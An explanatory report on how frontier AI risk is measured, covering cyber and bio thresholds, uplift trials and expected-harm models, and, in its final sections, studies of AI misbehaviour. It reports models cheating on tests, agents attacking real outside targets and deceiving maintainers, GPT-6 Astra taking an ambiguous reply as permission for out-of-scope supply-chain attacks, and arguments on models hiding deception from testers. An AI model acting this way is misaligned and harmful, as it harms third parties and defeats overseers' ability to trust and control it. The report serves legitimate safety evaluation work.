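According to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the researchers considered the results evidence that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached that conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months earlier. Zero Energy fits part of the threshold's wording well, since the models were given only a general goal and had to devise their own methods against a protected network. The wording about flaws in "many" real critical systems would need a different test.

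### A minimum threshold based on complete attacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared cyber threshold that an AI system would cross if its rate of complete attacks in The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, were "distinguishable from zero". This is the lowest of several planned thresholds. Higher ones would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-protected networks.

The threshold is zero because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a threshold such as 5% would need a reason for choosing it over 4% or 6%. The token limit matters because performance keeps rising with the token budget, so a model with no successes at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion.

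To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the proposal uses a Clopper–Pearson interval. This is an exact confidence interval for a success rate, and it works with small samples. For x successes in n runs, its 95% limits are the values of p that satisfy these equations:

Lower limit: P(x or more successes, if the true rate is p) = 0.025

Upper limit: P(x or fewer successes, if the true rate is p) = 0.025

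With two successes in ten runs, the limits are about 0.03 and 0.56. With no successes, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is the solution to (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which is about 0.31. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of nearly one in three.

The proposed threshold is crossed when the lower limit of the interval is above zero. One success is enough, however many runs there are, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed. With one success in ten runs, for example, the lower limit p satisfies 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 0.0025. The rule is therefore the same as "one complete attack", and the interval does not prevent a single run from deciding the result.

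"One complete attack" is still a reasonable rule. A model can't get through 32 connected steps by guessing, so a genuine success shows that it can complete the attack at least occasionally. A false alarm would most likely come from a fault in the simulation or from the model cheating. A confidence interval wouldn't detect either, so a person has to check the record of the run.

Missing a dangerous model is the bigger problem. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one complete attack, assuming the runs are independent.

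| True success rate | 10 runs | 72 runs | 368 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 52% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 40% | 97.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With ten runs, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would test below the threshold more often than not. An attacker who could run it 100 times would expect about five successes.

An alternative rule would require the lower limit to exceed 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the threshold on OpenAI's figure of two completions and crossed it on AISI's figure of three. This rule would prevent a single run from triggering the safeguards, but it would miss even more models whose success rate is low but real.

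A stricter alternative would require developers to show that the upper limit is low. If a model never succeeded, 72 runs would bring the upper limit just below 5%, and 368 runs would bring it just below 1%. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which used 73.1 million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $230, so 72 runs would cost about $17,000 and 368 runs about $85,000. Both sums are small for a company that spends $100 million or more on training, so cost is a weak reason to stop at ten runs.

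The interval accounts for luck on The Last Ones, but not for the differences between this network and the others that criminals might attack. More runs would not make the test more realistic, so several ranges with different designs would be better evidence than hundreds of runs on one.

The proposal has also dated quickly. Since the Zero Energy results, a threshold at the first completion of The Last Ones is useful mainly for less advanced developers and open-weight models. The most capable models need the higher thresholds, which still have no agreed test. A corrected version of Zero Energy could provide one for attacks on protected networks. But the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so AISI would also have to report partial progress to give developers time to prepare.

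### Tests of whether a model helps people

For biological weapons, the main concern at the lower thresholds is how much a model helps a person who lacks expertise. A test of the model's knowledge cannot measure this, because a layperson may not know what to ask, may not notice a mistake, and may lack the practical skill to follow a correct answer.

Laboratory work depends heavily on this kind of skill, and the later stages of making a weapon also require materials and equipment. Anterola and colleagues found that most biology tests concentrate on planning and other work with information. There are no agreed tests for the later physical stages, which could have the worst consequences. A model's failure on an easy knowledge test gives some reassurance, provided the testers elicited its best performance. Even if the model passes, a novice using it might still fail at the laboratory work.

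An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group a model and the other only the usual resources, such as the internet, and compare the results. Both groups work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for a virology task.

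Odds differ from probability, so the increase in the success rate depends on how many people in the internet group succeeded. If 10% had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% in the group with the model, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% had succeeded, it would mean about 82%, or only 1.6 times the rate. In both cases the participants produced a document and did not have to carry out the procedure.

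The research group Active Site ran a larger trial with novices in a laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and published the results in 2026. It randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without AI models on a series of tasks that together served as a proxy for more dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). CSIS notes that the models had no significant effect on completion.

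With only nine successes, this result is compatible with very different effects. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have made novices far less likely to finish or nearly three times as likely. The group with the models did better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis that combined the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely. The interval for that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, also includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

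The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. It also reveals little about the models of late 2026. It is hard for trials to keep up with new models, because developers release them during the months that researchers need to recruit people, run the experiment and analyse the results.

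Anthropic has used a doubled score as a warning signal in its uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. Two results came close, at 1.82 and 1.97 times the comparison group's score. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to mean much. If the comparison group had averaged 30 points out of 100, that would be the difference between 59.1 points and 60, which one participant's bad day could explain.

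A ratio also depends on how well people do without help. If the comparison group averages 55 points out of 100, no model can double its score, but if the group averages 2 points, doubling its score only brings it to 4. A more informative threshold would state the success rate with the model as well as the increase over the comparison group, and would require enough participants to distinguish a worrying increase from chance.

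Anthropic's account of its Claude Opus 4.7 model also shows that better trials cannot always settle whether a threshold has been crossed, because the wording of the threshold may itself be in question. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote that on a literal reading of its higher biological threshold, many models already give experts "significant help". It did not count this as crossing the threshold because it thought the literal wording did not match the danger its policy was meant to address.

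### METR's time horizon at its ceiling

METR's time horizon works much like Irregular's levels, with the time a skilled person needs for a task as the measure of difficulty. METR runs models on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the success rates. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In simplified form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

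Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and k is 1. The model would then complete 80% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 10% of 144-hour tasks. Any of these lengths could be reported as the model's time horizon, so the figure means little without its success rate. The 16 hours are also the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model spends working.

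To find the point where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, but it has few tasks long enough for the best models. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Models with horizons of 20 and 60 hours could get similar scores, and their estimated horizons would depend largely on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

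AISI has had the same problem with its shorter cyber tests. Every leading model has fully solved the basic tests since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Cheating adds further uncertainty. METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider its June 2026 figures robust. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in eight, cheating in five and failing in seven. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 65% if it counts as success.

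| How the tester scores cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As a failure | 8 of 20, or 40% |
| Leave those runs out | 8 of 15, or 53% |
| As a success | 13 of 20, or 65% |

The 50% horizon is below this length if runs with cheating are scored as failures, and above it if they are left out or counted as successes. Scoring them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on those runs as on the rest. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although a talent for shortcuts may be just as useful to an attacker.

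The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions in its cyber tests. The share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, so its success rate could change by up to 12.6 percentage points depending on how AISI scored them. If a single complete attack is enough to cross a threshold, one undetected case of cheating would be enough to give the wrong answer.

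## From test scores to expected harm

A test score does not show how much damage criminals would do with a model. Risk modelling combines the score with estimates of how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and how much each success would cost. For one kind of attack, the calculation is:

Expected harm = N × P × h

Expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $100 million. If a new model increases both the number of attempts and the success rate by 50%, to 15,000 and 3%, the expected harm more than doubles to $225 million, so the model has added $125 million.

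### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how to produce such an estimate. They developed the method at SaferAI, working mostly on cyberattacks, and intend it to work also for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that holds a small company's data to ransom. The categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small set of realistic ones that past data or the likely effects of AI make important.
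2. Build a risk model of each scenario. For an attack, this means the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. Crime statistics, incident reports and case studies supply most of the figures.
4. Choose indicators for the quantities in the model. These are usually scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
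5. Estimate the uplift by asking experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation, which gives a range for the total harm in a year.

The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate because AI can affect them differently. It may tempt people who previously lacked the skill, and it may let existing gangs work faster.

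Deciding how finely to divide the attack itself is harder. Small stages are easier to match with a test, and they help defenders see where to spend money. But experts who estimate many small stages may each imagine a different attack, so multiplying their estimates can give a result that fits none of the attacks they imagined. An expert judging one broad stage, such as whether a gang could get into a network, can also allow for routes that the modellers didn't list.

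SaferAI ran a small experiment to test whether expert review catches mistakes in the baseline. It sent a reviewer twelve probabilities with the reasons for each, after secretly falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one person reviewing one model, and smaller, unintentional errors may be harder to notice.

The fifth step turns a test score into an estimate of harm. Experts see about five benchmark tasks in order of difficulty. For each one, they estimate the attackers' chance of success if that were the hardest task the model could do reliably, meaning more than nine times in ten. Suppose the experts put a gang's chance of writing working malware at 40% without AI, 50% with a model that can do the second task, and 70% with a model that can do the fourth. For a new model that gets as far as the third task, the modellers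 can take a value between the last two estimates, about 60%, without asking the experts again. This saves a lot of work, but it relies on skill at the test carrying over to crime in the way the experts guessed.

### Multiplying the stages of an attack

If an attack needs every one of its stages to succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The table shows an invented attack with two easy stages and two hard ones.

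| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| AI perfects both easy stages | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| AI improves one hard stage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0243 |

Perfecting both easy stages raises the chance of success by less than a quarter, while a modest improvement at one hard stage triples it. A developer who tested only the first two stages would see perfect scores and could badly overestimate the change in risk. If the model later improved at the third stage, the same tests would not detect the improvement.

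Each probability has to be the chance of success given that the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. On average, each stage succeeds half the time, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true chance of passing both stages is 41%, because most attackers who get through the first stage are skilled and will probably get through the second.

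An attacker can complete some stages by more than one route. For example, they might get into a network by tricking an employee, with a 30% chance of success, or by exploiting a software flaw, with a 20% chance. If the attacker can try both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. Blocking one route therefore helps less than blocking a step in a simple chain, because the attacker can still use the other route.

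### Where the missing numbers come from

The modellers have to ask experts how much a gang would gain from a model that can solve a particular hacking puzzle, because no database records this. The usual approach is the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists anonymous feedback and controlled interaction among the method's core principles. SaferAI uses a variant in which experts first work alone, then discuss their answers, and then revise them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two.

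In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyberattack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to join a panel on ransomware attacks against small companies. This scenario required estimates of ten quantities for five benchmark tasks each, or 50 sets of estimates per expert in each round. The modellers reduced the work by leaving out anything at which attackers already succeeded at least 85% of the time. A single risk model can still take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

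The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One reason may be that a probability cannot exceed 100%, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so these estimates were least certain for the most capable models.

Some experts also seemed to judge their own uncertainty badly. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and how far their estimates were from the group's average, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. On a panel of nine, a mistake like that can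 noticeably change the result.

To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the modellers combined the estimates, the added risk based on the human panel could be more than ten times larger than the added risk based on the simulated experts.

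The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable model, which cannot be right if that model can do everything the weaker one can. The five personas all came from one language model, so their opinions were not independent and their closer agreement is little reason for confidence. *Scalable Delphi* cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios were biased upwards, so simply raising every simulated estimate to correct for the error would be risky.

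### Combining the estimates

A computer then combines the experts' estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each run it picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total harm. Using one expert per run avoids combining one person's view of the attackers with another's incompatible view of the damage. The results form a distribution, which a modeller can use to report, for instance, the chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion.

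It would be simpler to multiply the best guesses, but this can give a much lower figure. Suppose an expert thinks that 20 gangs will probably attempt an attack, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 150. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a distribution with the following average:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6 = (10 + 80 + 150) / 6 = 40

The average number of gangs is twice the best guess, because the true number could be far higher than the guess but not much lower. If three quantities had ranges of this shape, multiplying their best guesses would give an eighth of the average harm.

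The simulation's ranges show how unsure the experts are about the average damage, but leave out how much damage varies from one attack to the next. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method will probably underestimate the total harm when a few enormous attacks cause most of it, and they recommend modelling such attacks separately. The simulation also doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people will presumably attempt an attack that usually works.

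The AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the modelled risk in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, and the increase did not come mainly from any one of the four quantities. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right given how few people checked them.

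The study's results are also out of date because Cybench, one of its two benchmarks, is now too easy for the best models. To update them, the modellers would need a harder benchmark and a new round of estimates.

### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues used the same structure to estimate how much harm a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on what organisations spend on security. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime.

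They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimate the extra attempts that AI would make possible for each. For phishing that steals login details, the baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. They assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones succeed:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The table groups their ten kinds of attack into three.

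| Kind of attack | Yearly harm without AI | Added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| Common low-skill crime, including phishing and ransomware against small companies | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
| Break-ins at larger companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

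The test result affects only the estimate for break-ins at larger companies. Anterola and colleagues assume that each extra attempt has a 60% chance of success, Mythos Preview's completion rate on The Last Ones. At GPT-5.5's rate of 20%, the total would be $55.9 billion. At a rate of zero, it would still be $49.9 billion, because the estimate for low-skill crime would stay the same.

About three quarters of the estimate therefore comes from assumptions unrelated to the score, so it is a poor example of turning a test score into expected harm. This does not undermine the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, one complete simulated attack, because they justify it by the change in what models can do and not by the dollar figure.

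The calculation also counts only extra attempts. If the success rate of the 80 million existing phishing attempts rose from 10% to 12%, that would add another $16 billion.

### Release conditions as a multiplier

A model does more harm if more criminals can use it, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for public access. It rises to 2 for downloadable weights, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into other tools. For more restricted releases, the multiplier depends on the type of attacker.

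| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Vetting works best against low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check. A state's hackers could pose as a legitimate company, so their multiplier is 90 times higher. Break-ins at larger companies cause about half of the harm remaining under vetting, compared with about a quarter of the harm under public access.

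The same method can be used to calculate how much safeguards would have to reduce exposure. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5%, of its level under public access. That limit would be about 7.4% if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion a year, and about 0.74% if it costs $1 trillion.

An auditor could in principle check this by measuring the parts of the multiplier:

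Multiplier = access × capability × speed × missed detection + leakage

Suppose that 5% of criminals get past the identity check, the filters leave them 80% of the model's useful ability, limits on use halve their speed, and the monitor misses 40% of what they do. Multiplying these together gives 0.008. If theft of the model and misuse by insiders add 0.002, the multiplier is 0.01, or 1%, which is below the 1.5% limit. But if theft and insider misuse alone added 0.02, the developer could not meet the limit however carefully it vetted its users.

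Nobody has measured these quantities for a real service. The multipliers in the table are guesses, and Anterola and colleagues describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors and not as evidence that any existing scheme meets it.

### Which conclusion survives

The other inputs are mostly guesses too. Anterola and colleagues chose figures for the ten kinds of attack that would add up to $500 billion, so the large share of low-skill crime is an assumption. They entered single values and did not run the simulation that SaferAI's method calls for, so the $67.9 billion has no range of its own. Some of the values are hard to believe. For example, the baseline implies more than seven attacks a year that cost $3 billion or more each, and the public would probably have heard of them.

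They also set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although the same models can help companies detect intruders and find flaws to repair. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defensive AI prevented half of the added low-skill crime, and to $18.25 billion if it prevented all of it.

Their firmest conclusion is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. It holds with the lowest baseline, which gives $13.6 billion, or if defenders cancel out all the extra low-skill crime. It is less secure if several assumptions change together. The 60% success rate comes from an undefended simulated network. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply stage probabilities from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they get 8.4%. With that rate, the lowest baseline and no added low-skill crime, the total is only about $0.55 billion.

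That combination is probably too optimistic, so the conclusion is likely to be true. But it is a fairly weak conclusion, because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the central estimate for existing cybercrime, and almost any widely available tool that makes criminals slightly more productive would exceed that amount. The order of the release conditions is also convincing, since downloadable weights can hardly be safer than a service that vets its users. The size of the gaps between them is not convincing.

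The comparison with California's law is the weakest part, because the law's $1 billion figure concerns damage from a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues estimate a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a point of reference.

The answer to the legal question is very different, even with the same numbers. The average successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten kinds of attack, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks a year across those two, or one every 380 years. AI also adds about one successful attack on software suppliers every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. Some of those could well cost more than $1 billion, but a model that contains only the average can't be used to estimate how many. A yearly total may justify better safeguards against fraud, but it doesn't measure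 how likely a catastrophe is.

### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

The formula is the same for biological weapons, with deaths or injuries in place of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues found no reliable numbers to put into it. The number of sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often an attempt succeeds from beginning to end, and the harm per success is hypothetical. If a cybercrime model predicts ten times more damage and the damage doesn't appear, researchers know that something is wrong. They can't check a biological model this way because there are no outcomes to compare it with.

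Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but not a very useful one. If there had been no such attack in 30 years, and the rate had stayed the same, one could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 10% a year. Showing with the same confidence that it was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without an attack. The record also comes almost entirely from before capable AI, which may have changed the rate.

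The product rule can still show which stages matter most. As in the invented chain, a model could guarantee success at the stages that depend mainly on information and still add little to the overall risk, as long as the practical stages remained very hard.

That reassurance assumes that the hard stages will stay hard and that each has only one route through it. Anterola and colleagues doubt the first assumption because automation may gradually turn practical problems into informational ones. As for the second, if a stage had three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who could try them all would have a 27% chance, so a chain that included only one route would understate the risk.

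Expert panels could estimate the missing probabilities, and several organisations have done parts of this work. The research organisation RAND compared attack plans that teams produced with and without the language models of the time, and found no significant difference in the plans' viability. RAND judged whole plans, so its study gives no figures for the separate stages. No published exercise has estimated every stage, compared the result with a baseline and been accepted by several developers.

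Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only the form that a biological threshold might take. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if the simulated chance of success rose by more than an agreed factor, such as two, and most of the increase came from the hard stages. Nobody could apply this threshold today, because the estimates for those stages do not exist. Even a good panel could provide only opinions, with no experience to correct them.

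*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that precise measurement is not always feasible or appropriate, and describes a semi-quantitative approach that assigns numbers to categories. A panel might agree that a probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 without being able to defend any particular value. A regulator could still use that range, for example by requiring stronger safeguards whenever the upper end exceeds the regulator's limit.

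### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which. For each quantity, the modeller states how probable its values are given the quantities that point to it. New evidence about one quantity can then change the probabilities of others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, because they can combine test scores, incident reports and expert opinion and show how uncertain the result is.

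They use phishing as their example. AI can make phishing messages more realistic, better targeted and more numerous, but it also helps companies detect them. A network can include all of these influences, whereas Anterola and colleagues had to leave defence out.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a group of criminals is using a new model. Then the group's success rate doubles. The analyst would expect this 60% of the time if they were using the model and 20% of the time if they were not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

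(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.56

The network would then raise its estimates for everything that depends on whether the group has the model, such as the expected number of attacks next month.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) presents SaferAI's six steps and the Bayesian network as two separate approaches. They overlap, because SaferAI represents each of its nine cyber scenarios as a Bayesian network and runs its simulation on that network. They differ mainly in which questions the network can be used to answer. SaferAI's version works forwards from a benchmark score to a total, but Murray and colleagues note that it cannot be used to answer every question in between, such as how success at one stage changes the probability of success at another.

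A fuller network would need many more estimates. If a quantity depends on three others that can each be true or false, the modeller has to supply 8 probabilities for it, or 1,024 if it depends on ten. SaferAI's experts already found 50 sets of estimates demanding. Modellers can simplify these tables of probabilities, but each way of doing so adds an assumption about how the influences combine.

The extra work is easiest to justify for cybercrime, where new evidence arrives steadily. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month, a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. A few dozen well-documented cases like this would be enough to correct a network's poor estimates of how many people attack and how often they succeed. For biological weapons, a network could help experts see where they disagree,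 but there would be no attacks to update it with.

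## Measuring what a system does unasked

The estimates for cyberattacks and biological weapons all start with a number of attackers. If nobody tries to cause harm, the expected harm is zero, however capable the model is. These estimates therefore leave out the damage a model might do by itself while working on an ordinary task. When OpenAI decided what safeguards its Astra model needed, it considered the danger of criminals using the model separately from the danger that the model might take actions nobody had authorised.

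A similar formula can cover a model's own conduct:

Expected harm = U × r × h

U is the number of times people use the model in a year, r is the share of uses in which it does something harmful unasked (its propensity), and h is the average harm each time. Capability tests help estimate h, since a more skilled model can do more damage, but they do not measure r. Because U can be in the millions, even a very small r can matter.

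### What a propensity measure needs

To measure a propensity, a tester has to define the behaviour, choose situations to test it in, count how often it occurs in them, and give a reason to expect a similar rate in real use. An accident at AISI in July 2026 shows how difficult each of these steps can be.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

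An action is "unsanctioned" only if it crosses a boundary, and the boundary here was partly unclear. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack, but OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that, with open internet access and no filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The set-up explains part of what happened, but no reasonable reading of the task includes deceiving a stranger to get malicious code approved. Some agents also went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

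The rate depends on what the tester counts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Measured by runs, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so several of the ten out-of-bounds runs may have had a common cause. An ordinary confidence interval assumes independent runs, so it would overstate the certainty of these results.

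AISI could not say how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. It was also unsure when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and how far they believed the scenario was fictional.

### Karnofsky's four difficulties

Holden Karnofsky anticipated such problems in his blog essay *AI safety seems hard to measure*, which gives four reasons why an AI system could pass its safety tests and still be dangerous.

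The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he was good at hiding his drug use. Testers see only behaviour, so they may be unable to tell an AI that behaves well from one that has learned to appear to behave well. Training can make this harder. If developers penalise every lie they catch, the model may learn to stop lying or to lie only where they won't catch it, and the measured rate of lying falls in both cases.

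The King Lear problem is that an AI system may behave well only while people can correct it or switch it off. It is named after Shakespeare's king, who divided his kingdom between the daughters who flattered him, and they turned on him once he had given up control. To find out how a system behaves when people can't stop it, someone would have to put it in that position, and it would then be too late to act on a bad result.

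Karnofsky's lab mice problem is that the AI systems of the time were too limited to show the behaviour that worried him most, such as skilful deception. Researchers were like doctors who want to learn about human medicine but can experiment only on mice. His first contact problem is that AI systems might eventually become far more capable than people. Nobody has any experience of that, so methods that worked on earlier systems could fail. He compared preparing for such systems to preparing for the arrival of extraterrestrials.

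The lab mice problem has become less serious since he wrote. AISI noted that the kind of deception its agents used in July had until recently been "largely theoretical". Researchers can now study real examples of it. But models that can deceive strangers may also be able to deceive testers, which makes the Lance Armstrong problem worse.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, responded to a draft of the essay in *Truth and Advantage*. It argued that a model can sometimes achieve its aims better by deceiving the people in charge, and that this is a fact about the world, not a defect in the model. Developers could try to change the situation so that deception doesn't help, keep the model from noticing that it helps, or keep the model from taking advantage of it. Keeping the model from noticing seems the least reliable, because a capable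 model can work out a missing fact from others it knows.

Karnofsky considered the discussion that followed somewhat beside his point, but the argument is directly useful for measurement. If a model can complete each of 1,000 test tasks honestly and never deceives anyone, that is little evidence about what it would do in a task it could complete only by deception. A good set of test situations has to include some in which the bad behaviour would help the model complete its task.

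### Two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders

AISI tried such situations on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could affect a real system. AISI again switched off the filters, this time to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it, and counted how often it attacked software outside the test to succeed.

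Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a target outside them.

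OpenAI, however, reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had simulated tens of thousands of coding tasks from its internal work and flagged misbehaviour by severity. The security company Socket gives the counts in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The percentages for OpenAI's test are based on the assumption that both models did the same number of tasks.

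| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: complete attack outside the scope of a simulated cyber test | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs | 4.6 times as often |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in a simulated coding task | 34 in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) | 73 flags (0.135%) | About half as often |

Both results can be correct, because the tests covered different behaviour and situations. AISI based its scenarios on earlier incidents in which models had attacked outside targets, whereas most of OpenAI's coding tasks probably gave the model little reason to break a rule. AISI's figure may partly reflect skill, since a model has to be good at hacking to complete an attack. But Astra also took other unauthorised steps more often, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

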